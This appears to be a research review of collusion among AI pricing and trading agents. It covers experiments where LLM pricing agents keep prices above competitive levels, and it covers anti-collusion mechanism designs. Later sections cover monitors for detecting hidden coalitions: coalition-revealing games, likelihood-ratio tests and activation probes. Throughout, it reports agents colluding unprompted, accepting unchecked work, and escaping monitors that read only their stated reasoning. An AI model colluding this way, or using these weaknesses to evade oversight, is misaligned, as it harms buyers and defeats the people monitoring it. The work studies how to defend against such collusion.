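In the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu examined petrol stations in Germany. According to Lee's summary, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Grondin and colleagues object that studies like this cannot distinguish collusion from better pricing. A station that adopts new software may get a better estimate of what its customers will pay, and raise its price for that reason alone. This is a fair objection to a simple before-and-after comparison. But better estimates explain less well why margins did not rise when only one station adopted, since they should help a lone adopter too, so the interaction between stations seems to affect margins.

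Interaction need not mean collusion, however. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that all sellers' prices can rise when one seller can change its prices faster than the others. Pairs of stations that both adopt software may also differ from other pairs in ways that affect margins. The petrol study is not evidence about language models. Keppo and colleagues note that the use of language models in pricing is too recent to have produced much public data.

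### Attempts to bring prices down

The simplest remedy is an instruction not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues added one to GPT-5-mini's prompt, the price between two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. At that price, each seller would earn only about a tenth of the competitive profit. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to use such a prompt and that regulators may be unable to check whether they do.

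In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Without intervention, 76% of runs with the profit ending finished above the competitive price, but only about 5% finished above the monopoly price. With the undercutting ending, 29% finished above the competitive price. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not eliminate them.

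Changing the payoffs worked better. Garra subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, as if a court might later make them pay for overcharging. Prices under the profit ending were then close to the competitive level, and the significant difference between the two endings disappeared.

Damages can help by raising the threshold for sustaining a high price. In the example with profits of 10, 18 and 4, suppose each seller expects to pay damages of 3 for every round in which both keep the price high, and a seller that undercuts pays nothing. Cooperating then earns 7 instead of 10, and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.79. If expected damages are 6, cooperating earns no more than punishment does, so no seller has a reason to keep the price high.

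Adding another participant to the market, which Garra calls an active random entrant, had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant, whichever ending the agents had. A real new competitor would seek a profit and might instead learn to follow the others' high prices, as the third seller did in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

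## Rules that a group cannot profitably game

A buyer asks three sellers to bid on one repair. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. A seller acting alone has no reason to lie about its cost, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. If the sellers' costs are $60, $70 and $100 and all three bid their costs, the first seller wins and the buyer pays $70.

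Two sellers can game the rule together. If the second seller doesn't bid, the second-lowest bid is the third seller's $100, so the buyer pays $100. The first seller earns $30 more than before and can share that gain with the second, which would have lost anyway.

The buyer could set a reserve of $80, the most it will pay. An honest auction still costs $70, and collusion raises the price to $80 at most, even if all three sellers take part. The buyer could instead offer $75 to any seller that wants the job. No group can raise that price, but the buyer pays $5 more than in an honest auction. Both measures also prevent some trades. If the buyer values the repair at $120 and the sellers' costs are $90, $100 and $100, the original auction leads to a deal at $100, while the reserve and the fixed offer lead to none.

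The best choice depends on how common collusion is. Suppose the sellers' costs are $60, $70 and $100 in nine auctions out of ten and $90, $100 and $100 in the tenth. The buyer does best on average with the original auction if the first two sellers collude less than about 11% of the time, with the reserve if they collude between 11% and 50% of the time, and with the fixed offer if they collude more often.

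A fixed offer protects the buyer's price, but colluding sellers can still take work from honest ones. At $75, the first two sellers both want the job, and each has an even chance if the buyer chooses at random. The third seller could also accept, planning to pass the job to the first if chosen. This raises the pair's chance of getting the job to two in three and lowers the second seller's to one in three. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, prove that colluders can crowd out honest bidders in a similar way when a seller posts a price for a limited number of items.

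Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, finds that a posted price followed by a knockout auction gives the best worst-case revenue when bidders for a single good may collude. Cartels hold knockout auctions privately to decide which member gets the goods, but here the seller of the good runs the auction openly. In the repair example, the $60 seller would outbid the $70 seller for the right to do the job at $75, so the work would go to the cheaper one.

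### Degrees of protection

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting alone, whatever the others do. The original auction meets this standard.

A rule is *group strategy-proof* if no coalition can manipulate it to make one member better off without making another worse off. The auction fails this test because the first seller gains $30 and the second loses nothing. Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018), in *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, also mention a weaker version, which rules out only manipulations that benefit every member. The auction satisfies the weaker version because the second seller gains nothing until the first one pays it. A designer who relied on that version would approve the auction even though the first seller can profit by bribing the second.

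Even the stricter version does not account for bribes. If standing aside cost the second seller one dollar, the manipulation would no longer count as a violation, although the first seller could easily repay it. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, therefore consider the coalition's combined payoff. A mechanism is *t-truthful* if no coalition of up to t participants can raise that total by misreporting. *Full collusion-proofness with side payments* requires the same for coalitions of every size.

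The last two standards are equivalent when t is at least 2. Goldberg and Hartline prove that a mechanism that resists collusion by any pair must offer each participant a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid, and such a mechanism also resists larger coalitions.

The proof compares what participant A loses by misreporting with what its partner B gains. If A changes its bid by a small amount, it loses at most that amount times the change in its chance of winning. In a 2-truthful mechanism, B cannot gain more than this. If a large change in A's bid is split into k equal steps, the limits on B's gain add up to (1/k) × (total change in bid) × (total change in A's chance of winning). Since k can be arbitrarily large, B's gain must be zero, so A's bid cannot affect B.

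This is very restrictive when the buyer wants only one repair. The buyer would have to choose the seller before hearing any answers, for instance by lottery, and make its $75 offer to that seller alone. A third of the time it would pick the seller whose cost is $100 and get no repair.

Prices set in advance can also bring in far less money. Suppose a firm sells copies of a program to customers who value it at between $1 and $100. Goldberg and Hartline show that, for some sets of customers, any mechanism that sets prices in advance earns at most about 22% of what the best single price would earn. The firm could find that price only by looking at the bids.

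In large markets, accepting a small chance of manipulation can recover much of this loss. Suppose 1,000 customers bid and the firm wants to know how many would pay $50. Five colluders can change the count by at most five. If the firm rounds the count to steps of 100 from a secret random starting point, the five can change the rounded figure only about 5% of the time. Goldberg and Hartline use rounding of this general kind to set prices that come close to the best profit and are rarely open to influence by a small coalition. The method does not help in small markets, such as one where a buyer faces three sellers.

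Mihalák and colleagues get around the restriction by limiting what participants can know. If every seller's cost per unit of work is either low or high, a buyer can often choose the cheapest combination and pay a price halfway between the two for each unit without giving any seller a reason to bribe another. But when the buyer wants the cheapest route through a network whose links have different owners, no bribeproof mechanism exists once costs can take a third value, and none resists coalitions of three.

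### Colluders who keep secrets from each other

These standards assume that colluders can always strike a deal, but in practice private information can prevent one. Suppose the $60 seller thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be $70 or $120, while the third seller's is $100. Paying the rival to stand aside gains the first seller $30 if the rival's cost is $70 and nothing if it is $120. Since a $120 rival would pretend to be a $70 one to get the bribe, the deal is worth only $15 on average to the first seller. If a $70 rival wants at least $18 to give up its chance of winning, they cannot agree, even when the rival's cost really is $70 and a deal would have earned the pair $30.

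In 1997, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort modelled collusion as a side contract offered to the agents by an imaginary go-between. The contract specifies what each agent will report and who pays whom. The go-between wants to maximise the agents' joint profit but does not know their *types*, meaning their private costs or values. The contract must therefore give each agent a reason to sign and to tell the go-between the truth. A mechanism is collusion-proof in this sense if the go-between cannot raise the agents' joint profit above what they would earn by reporting honestly.

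This standard is easier to meet than full collusion-proofness. Economists later proved that, in many settings with risk-neutral agents, a principal can do as well when the agents can collude as when they cannot. Such results often assume that agents first commit to participate and collude only over their reports. A cartel that also decides who will bid, as the two repair sellers did, is harder to defend against.

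Weakening the standard for collusion-resistance does not always give the designer more options. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, studied the fees that users bid to have blockchains process their transactions. They counted as collusion only deals that every colluder would want to join and honour. With a single bidder, the mechanisms that were both truthful and collusion-resistant were still exactly those with a posted price that is not too high.

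Colluders who know each other well are more dangerous. In *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions*, Gorelkina (2018) assumes that a cartel can agree only if every member knows that the contract is worth joining and keeping, and knows that the others know this too. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) describes a cartel that coordinates well enough to pay the lowest possible total for any allocation, and so behaves like a single bidder.

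AI agents may find it easier than firms to reach that point. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that agents could make their promises more credible by sharing some of their code or reasoning with each other. Agents with the same owner need not bargain at all. It would be risky to rely on a mechanism that is safe only if agents cannot verify each other's claims.

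### One bidder under several names

A single bidder can also pose as several unrelated bidders. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others get. *Leveraging Collusion In Combinatorial Auctions* explains that bidding one's true value is always best for a single bidder, and that honest bids give the items to the bidders who value them most.

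Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder values the pair at $80, a rival values it at $100, and neither has any use for a single item. If both bid honestly, the rival wins both items and pays $80. But the first bidder could enter under two names and bid $100 for a different item under each. These bids total $200, so the first bidder wins both items.

The first name pays the difference between what the others would have got without it and what they get with it. Without it, they would have got $100, either from the rival's bid for the pair or from the second name's bid for one item. With it, they still get $100, from the second name. The first name therefore pays nothing, and neither does the second. The seller loses $80 in revenue, and the items go to the bidder who values them less.

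Two real bidders who each wanted one item and valued it at $40 could agree to do the same thing. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because each already pays nothing.

The attack works because each name makes the other more valuable. The first name adds nothing to the highest total bid when the rival is the only other bidder, but it adds $100 when the second name also bids. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of markets in which AI agents trade without a central platform, report that VCG auctions resist false names if the possible bids rule out this pattern. Other auctions resist them by fixing the allowed bundles and minimum prices in advance. Sun and colleagues stress that these guarantees cover one participant with many identities, not several participants who collude.

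### Paying for honest reports

Some mechanisms collect opinions instead of bids. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) designed payments that reward honest reviews. In their example, 80% of plumbers are good and satisfy 90% of their customers, while the other 20% satisfy 15%. Alice has just hired a plumber. The review site pays her only if her report matches another customer's. She gets $1.54 if both reports are positive and $2.62 if both are negative.

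If Alice is satisfied, her plumber is probably good, so she puts the chance that the other customer is satisfied at 87%. An honest report then earns her $1.34 on average and a false one $0.34. If she is dissatisfied, the averages are $1.60 and $0.60. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If all customers agreed to report "bad" whatever happened, each would get $2.62 every time, compared with about $1.40 on average for honesty. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes *partial implementation*, which requires only that the desired outcome be one equilibrium, from *full implementation*, which requires every equilibrium to give a desired outcome. Partial implementation is weak protection against colluders, because they can choose the equilibrium that pays them best.

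Jurca and Faltings remove the temptation to collude by collecting at least four reports and rewarding a report mainly when all but one of the others agree with it. This happens fairly often among honest customers, since even a good plumber disappoints some of them. If a coalition's reports are unanimous, its members get nothing, and a member that reports something different earns a little.

This works against customers who all follow the same script. If colluders can each follow a different script, protection depends on having enough honest reporters. When colluders make up more than half of the group, they can offset the honest reports with opposite ones, so no payments can make honesty the best choice for each colluder whatever the others report. In simulations, protection cost almost nothing extra while colluders were less than a third of the group, but the cost rose steeply after that.

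Jurca and Faltings prove that one honest report from someone else is enough to keep a single owner of many identities honest, even if the owner controls all the other reports. This does not escape the limit above, because the requirement is weaker here, and honesty has to be best only for the owner's identities as a group. The payments also become very large once the owner controls more than half of the reports. If all reporters collude and share the money, no scheme works, because they can submit whichever set of reports pays most.

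The payments in Alice's example make honesty worth only $1 more than lying. If a plumber offered $50 for a good review, the payments would have to be about 50 times as large to match that offer.

The scheme also assumes that reports agree because they reflect the same plumber. AI reviewers that run on similar models might agree because they make the same mistakes, and the scheme would still reward them. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Sun and colleagues show that if each reviewer errs 20% of the time and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the majority can be wrong at least 6% of the time however large the group is. In their test with eight small models, committees of one, three, five and seven all typically approved 44 or 45 of 72 answers that people had rated as poor. This was partly because most of the models were individually too lenient.

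### Treating suspects differently

Most of these rules treat everyone alike, but Kudva and colleagues' auction uses a program called a classifier to guess which bidders are colluding, perhaps from their size or past bids. The auction sells identical items to bidders who want one each. Everyone who gets an item pays the same price, but suspected colluders can buy only what is left after the other bidders have bought theirs.

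The auctioneer sets the price by reading the bids of presumed honest bidders, starting with the lowest, and never sets it below a bid it has already read. A bidder whose bid influenced the price therefore cannot win at that price. Suspects' bids have no effect on the price or on what is left for them as a group. If the classifier makes no mistakes, honest bidding is best for everyone, including the coalition.

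Kudva and colleagues simulated sales of 10 items to 110 bidders. They measured revenue, the total value of the items to the winners, and the honest bidders' share of that value, each relative to a VCG auction without collusion. The table shows the worst result on any of these measures at any level of collusion from 10% to 90% of bidders, for two assumptions about how much bidders value the items:

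| | Evenly spread values | Mostly low values |
|---|---|---|
| New auction, suspects chosen by coin toss | 80% | 57% |
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |

Since a coin toss cannot identify colluders, much of the protection must come from the auction's design. Better classifiers still help, especially if they rarely accuse honest bidders. Kudva and colleagues' bounds imply that false accusations do more harm than missed colluders, because they push honest bidders to the back of the queue, where colluders can crowd them out. The simulations assume that the auctioneer knows how values are distributed and that colluders follow a particular strategy, so real colluders might find a better one.

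### Beliefs and persuasion

*Robust mechanism design* usually refers to designing rules without relying on assumptions about what participants believe about one another. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked in 2005 what such rules can achieve. Suppose the buyer of the repair pays the winner its own bid. The $60 seller should then bid just under $70 if it expects the $70 seller to compete, and just under $100 if it expects that seller to stay away, so the buyer cannot predict the price without knowing what the sellers believe. If the buyer instead pays the second-lowest bid, the $60 seller does best to bid $60 in both cases. But two colluding sellers can still raise the price from $70 to $100, so robustness to beliefs does not protect against coalitions.

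Sun and colleagues measure protection against coalitions by how much a coalition can gain. A mechanism is *(τ, B)-collusion-resistant* if no coalition of up to τ agents can raise its expected joint payoff by more than B. With the costs in the repair example, a pair of sellers can gain $30 in the original auction but only $10 with the reserve. A t-truthful mechanism has B = 0 for coalitions of up to t agents. The definition lets a designer accept a small, known gain to coalitions in return for fewer lost trades. Unlike (k, t)-robustness, it does not account for unpredictable agents outside the coalition. Sun and colleagues point out that signatures and payment authorisations, which agent-payment systems rely on, do not limit a coalition's gain.

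They also define *persuasion robustness*, which requires an agent's bid to stay the same when another party rewords a message without changing the relevant facts. Strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that an agent knows its own value and chooses its bid accordingly.

Suppose messages can shift each bid in a second-price sale by up to $5. One bidder values the item at $100 and the other at $91. If messages lower the first bid to $95 and raise the second to $96, the item goes to the bidder who values it less, a loss of $9 in value. Sun and colleagues prove that this loss can approach but never exceed twice the largest shift, or $10 in this example.

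The seller can profit without knowing anyone's value. A sales pitch that raises both bids by $5 also raises the price by $5, without changing who wins. If the bidders value the item at $100 and $98, the winner pays $103, more than the item is worth to it.

Sun and colleagues propose that each agent fix its value before it reads any messages, then calculate its bid from a standard list of verified facts. This restores persuasion robustness, but somebody has to choose the facts, and too short a list could leave out something the buyer needs to know. The $5 limit is an assumption, and calculating the possible loss for a real model requires measuring how far messages can move its bids.

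### Actions the designer did not foresee

All these guarantees cover only the actions in the designer's model. AISI's agenda includes studying how well safety mechanisms hold up when an AI agent can do things its principal never considered. It starts from a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed in 2015 that if a principal doesn't know everything an agent can do, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces.

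Suppose the agent is paid 20% of its output and the principal knows of one option open to it, which produces $100 and costs the agent $10. The agent's pay is $20, so its profit is $10. It will choose an option the principal doesn't know about only if its profit is at least $10, which requires at least $50 of output. The principal keeps 80% of the output, so it gets at least $40 whichever option the agent chooses.

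But as AISI points out, Carroll's result assumes that no action can seriously harm the principal. If the unknown option produces $60 of output but also exposes the principal's customer records, the agent still earns more than before, and the guarantee no longer protects the principal. The attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the evaluation, was this kind of action.

A buyer can limit its own spending with a reserve, but a reserve does not limit the damage an agent can do outside the auction. Restricting what agents can do would reduce that damage but also make them less useful. AISI lists the best trade-off between reducing damage and keeping agents useful as an open problem.

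## Detecting a hidden coalition

Most of the mechanisms in the previous section work without identifying the colluding agents. A platform that knows which agents are colluding can exclude them, or serve them last as Kudva and colleagues' auction does. To find them, it can create situations in which partners would act differently from strangers, or watch how the agents ordinarily behave.

### Games that expose partners

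Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, test whether two agents are partners by having them play a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs, with X's first, are:

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **X defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The platform makes "defect" the default for both agents and checks whether either changes it. Independent agents keep the default, because an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1. Colluding agents who share their payoffs both switch to cooperating, which raises their total from 2 to 6.

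Testing every pair among ten agents would take 45 games, but in theory fewer might be enough. Ten agents can form coalitions in 115,975 ways, counting a lone agent as a coalition of one, and each game gives one yes-or-no answer. Sixteen answers can distinguish at most 65,536 possibilities, so the platform needs at least 17 games.

The platform can run fewer games by combining them. Suppose agent 1 plays the dilemma with all nine others at once and receives the sum of the payoffs. If no agent changes a default, agent 1 has no partners, and one game has ruled out nine pairs. If any agent does, the platform repeats the test with half of the nine and keeps halving the candidates until it finds a partner. For n agents, this method takes at most n log₂ n + 3n games. With ten agents that limit is 63, so the platform might as well test all 45 pairs. With 1,000 agents it is about 13,000, compared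 with 499,500 pairs.

A later paper, *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024), reduces the number much further by recording which agents change their default, instead of only whether anyone does. It uses a one-sided dilemma in which one agent can give up 1 so that another gains 2. The first agent accepts only if the two are partners, because the pair gains 1 overall.

Suppose there are four agents, and the hidden coalitions are {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the first round, each agent can help any agent with a lower number, and the platform sees only whether it helps anyone:

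- Agent 2 can help agent 1 but does not.
- Agent 3 can help agents 1 and 2, and helps someone.
- Agent 4 can help agents 1, 2 and 3, and helps someone.

In the second round, agents 3 and 4 can help only agent 1. Agent 3 refuses, so its partner must be agent 2. Agent 4 accepts, so its partner is agent 1. The platform has identified the whole structure in two rounds.

Because the searches for all the agents run at the same time, the method needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, which is five for ten agents and eleven for 1,000. A platform that could also see whom each agent helped would need only one round.

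All this assumes that partners share their payoffs completely, always choose the most profitable option and do not respond strategically to the test. It also assumes that coalitions do not change during the test. Both papers leave the harder cases to future work.

Language-model agents might also help agents outside their coalition. An agent that cares more than half as much about a stranger's payoff as about its own would give up 1 so that the stranger gained 2. The volunteers in the Hugging Face attack might have made this trade, and they would have looked like everyone's partners in the test. Two agents with the same owner would look like a coalition even if they harmed nobody. The games identify agents with shared interests, but the platform still has to find out whether those agents are colluding.

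### Auctions as tests

Few platforms can make their users play invented games, but many run auctions. Xu and colleagues adapted their method to second-price auctions in which the platform sets a separate reserve price for each bidder, a format common in online advertising.

Suppose four bidders value an item at $100, $80, $60 and $50, and the platform wants to know whether the $100 and $60 bidders are partners. It sets a reserve price of $80 for the $60 bidder and $100 for everyone else. If all four bid honestly, the $100 bidder wins, pays $100 and gains nothing. If the two are partners, the $100 bidder can lower its bid, let its partner win at $80 and then take the item, for a joint gain of $20. If they are not partners, nobody gains by bidding dishonestly.

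The platform cannot choose who will value an item most, so it has to wait for suitable items. In simulations with 1,000 bidders in randomly drawn coalitions, it identified every coalition within about 16,000 auctions in half of the runs and within about 19,500 in 99% of them. The method in the later paper would need at most 66 auctions if no coalition had more than five members, but this requires one answer per bidder and a platform that can choose how much each bidder values each item.

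Even the slower method requires the platform to know the bidders' values before it sets the reserves, and a platform that knew them exactly would have little need for an auction. Xu and colleagues suggest that the platform could estimate the values from long experience with the bidders, but errors in the estimates could make an honest bidder look like a colluder.

### Testing for an unknown group

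A monitor that can only watch has to judge whether the agents' behaviour fits collusion better than honesty. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio,

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x),

where p₁(x) is the probability of seeing the data x if the agents are colluding, and p₀(x) the probability if they are honest. When both probabilities are known exactly, the best test raises an alarm if Λ is high enough. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more of the guilty.

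The claim that some agents are colluding does not determine p₁, because p₁ depends on which agents they are. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, each with its own likelihood ratio. The monitor can use the largest of these ratios or their average. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best whichever group is colluding, and think that probably none exists.

Suppose a monitor gives each of four agents a suspicion score. Honest agents' scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One possible rule looks at the highest score. Another looks at the gap between the average of the top two scores and the average of the bottom two. To limit false alarms to 5%, the monitor should raise an alarm if the highest score is above 2.23 under one rule, or if the gap is above 2.39 under the other. Each rule catches a case that the other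 misses:

| Scores | Highest | Gap | Which rule raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6, 0.2, 0.0, −0.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | Highest score |
| 1.9, 1.7, −0.6, −0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | Gap |

Rose and colleagues derive both rules from the likelihood ratio under different assumptions. The highest score works best when collusion shows up strongly in one agent, and the gap works best when it shows up moderately in two. To choose between the two rules, a monitor would need to know how collusion affects the scores.

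Not knowing the group's size is less of a problem. Rose and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those in the example, the most suspicious group of any size consists of the agents with the highest scores. A monitor watching ten agents therefore needs to check only nine groups, one for each size from two to ten. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses a search of this general kind, which statisticians first developed to find unusual regions on a map.

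### Evidence that builds up

A monitor that runs a new test every day will eventually flag almost every honest group. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, it will flag more than half of honest groups within 14 days.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. On the repair platform from an earlier section, suppose that colluding sellers give each other top marks 80% of the time, while honest sellers do so 50% of the time. The ratio for a pair of sellers starts at 1. Each top mark multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each lower mark by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the pair is honest, top and lower marks are equally likely, so the ratio stays the same on average.

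A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that an honest pair's ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor can therefore check after every mark, raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, and accuse no more than 5% of honest pairs. Seven top marks in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. A colluding pair triggers it after about 17 marks on average.

If the monitor is watching ten sellers and does not know which of the 45 pairs to suspect, it can average the pairs' ratios and keep the same guarantee. One guilty pair's ratio would then have to reach about 900 by itself, which takes about 36 marks. This is only about twice as much evidence as the monitor needs when it suspects one particular pair.

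The guarantee fails if the monitor is wrong about how honest agents behave. If honest sellers in fact gave top marks 70% of the time, their ratios would tend to rise, and the monitor would eventually accuse every honest pair. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a failure of this kind, in which rewording the agents' prompts alone broke a detector's false-alarm guarantee, and describes a way to restore it.

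### Reading the agents' activations

The suspicion scores can come from the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about the model from its activations. Rose and colleagues trained probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones and combined the scores of all the agents in a group.

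Rose and colleagues trained the probes on one part of NARCBench, a benchmark they built for this purpose. It contains 50 committee decisions in which four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusive version, two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and can talk privately beforehand. For example, one committee has to decide which of two patients gets a liver, and the colluders favour a patient backed by the hospital's largest donor. They kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

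They then tested the probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing, and on a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly worked as a team. They tried five ways of combining the scores or activations, including the highest-score and gap rules.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every collusive run above every honest one gets 1. The table shows the best and worst of the five methods for each model:

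| | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, best method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Blackjack, worst method | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Other tasks, best method | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Other tasks, worst method | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Rose and colleagues emphasise the 0.99 to 1.00 in the top row. But they picked the best method for each model after seeing the test results, and anyone running a monitor would have to choose a method beforehand. For GPT-OSS, the gap rule did worse than guessing on blackjack. The Qwen and Llama results are more convincing, because all five methods worked on blackjack with those models.

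The probes may also be responding to the colluders' secret instructions instead of the collusion, since the honest agents had no such instructions. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and giving all four agents the same final prompt. As a check, they also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But none of those agents had secret instructions, so the check can't show whether the original probes respond to the instructions or the collusion. A better comparison would include agents that received the instructions and refused to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* points out that two earlier detectors based on behaviour also lacked this comparison.

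A probe that responds to secret instructions could still be useful to a company that fears someone has tampered with its agents' prompts, but it would be less useful against agents that start colluding without being told to.

Collusion was harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, the best AUROC on the six tasks other than blackjack fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Collusion in blackjack remained easy to detect.

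*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) describes a method that needs no examples of collusion. The method measures how much each agent's activations reveal about every other agent's, then divides the agents into two groups whose activations reveal little about each other. The agents in the experiments were small networks that learned to coordinate because they shared rewards. The language-model tests treated positions in a text as agents, so the method has not yet been shown to find a coalition of language-model agents. The method might also mistake agents that have read the same document for a coalition, since their activations would be related too.

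### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that had no instructions to collude. In a set-up from another study, two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug prevents them from sending enough of the work to be checked properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. The researchers counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusive.

The probes transferred only partly. Two of the five methods had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three did no better than guessing. A language model read the agents' written justifications and reflections from 229 collusive rounds and found mentions of coordinating in only 2.

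The labels are doubtful, so this result is only weak evidence against probes and transcripts. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring at least two agents to take the harmful action, yet they counted rounds in which only one did. They also acknowledge that the agents may have just judged the work badly. If many of the 229 rounds were honest mistakes, the agents had no coordination to mention in those rounds, and even a perfect collusion detector would have scored poorly.

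A second test recreated part of the Hugging Face incident, with a message board where agents could share solutions. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution, which is too few to judge the probes.

Reading what agents write is not always enough to detect collusion, even when they are certainly colluding. On the blackjack task, language models given just the transcripts detected collusion reliably only if they had already seen examples of that kind. For pricing agents, *Faithful yet Collusive* found no clear relationship between how much a model colluded and how accurately its stated reasoning described its behaviour, so a regulator could not rely on that reasoning alone. The reasoning can still be informative, since the most collusive of the nine models tested openly described its cooperative intentions.

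### How many accusations would be false

A detector with a high AUROC can still accuse mostly honest agents. With Llama on the six other tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs when Rose and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose a platform applied a detector with these rates to 10,000 groups of agents:

| Groups that collude | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups accused | Accusations that are false |
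|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 380 | 90 | 19% |
| 1% | 38 | 99 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 100 | 96% |

If 1% of groups collude, nearly three in four accusations are false. Catching every colluding group would only reduce this to about half, because some of the honest groups, which make up the other 99%, would still be accused.

The true figures could be worse, because the six tasks included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. A threshold that none of the 36 exceeded could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. If the rate were 8% and 1% of groups colluded, about 95% of accusations would be false.

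The alarm at 20 to 1 has a similar weakness, because it limits the share of honest pairs that the monitor accuses but not the share of accusations that are false. If 1% of pairs collude, a pair whose ratio has just reached 20 is still about five times as likely to be honest as colluding. To be 95% sure that a pair is colluding, the monitor would have to wait until the ratio reached 1,881. In the repair example, a colluding pair would reach that ratio after about 40 marks instead of 17.

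The platform could also run a second detector with the same error rates on the 137 groups accused in the middle row, which would leave about 14 colluding groups and one honest one. These figures assume that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same activations. Together, the two detectors would also miss about 86 of the 100 colluding groups.

Rose and colleagues conclude that a single reading is not enough for tasks like these and recommend accumulating evidence over many interactions. They describe how to turn their scores into a running test but have not yet tried it on a large scale.

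### Agents from different organisations

Probes require access to activations. A company has this access if it runs all the agents itself on models with downloadable weights. The provider of a closed model can also probe it, even though customers cannot. But on a marketplace where many firms send their own agents, usually nobody can probe all of them.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers how a platform could detect a hidden coalition, such as suppliers' agents that secretly agree who will win each contract. The platform sees only the agents' actions, such as the messages they send and the tools they use, and sometimes only some of these. Ghanem proposes combining several statistical signs of coordination into one score but has not yet measured how well this works.

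One proposed way to detect a coalition is to shuffle the agents' identities. On the repair platform, a monitor could randomly reassign the sellers' names in the ratings record thousands of times. If the sellers favour each other more in the real record than in 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Besides collusion, the pattern might arise because the sellers all do excellent work, or because agents that run on the same model behave alike without any contact.

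Ghanem would set the alarm threshold using episodes known to be honest. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of those episodes exceed. A live marketplace may have no such episodes. If 5% of the episodes assumed to be honest were collusive and had the highest scores, the threshold would be so high that the monitor would catch only about one in five similar cases in future.

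A platform can also audit results instead of agents. *Faithful yet Collusive* recommends checking whether prices stay above the competitive level, which doesn't require access to the models. But the auditor needs data on the whole market, and high prices may not show which agents are responsible.

An audit that finds no collusion still needs to be checked for errors. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of a real incident, reports that every unexplained zero in its results was caused by a bug in the analysis.

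Rival suppliers could not inspect one another's agents, but a model provider could probe them all if they all ran on its model. The suppliers would have to trust the provider with evidence about their business, and it could not see agents that ran on other companies' models.

The auction tests avoid this problem because they rely only on bids and on reserve prices that the marketplace sets. A marketplace could use these tests regardless of who owned the agents, provided it could estimate bidders' values well enough.

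## Negotiating with an agent that may deceive

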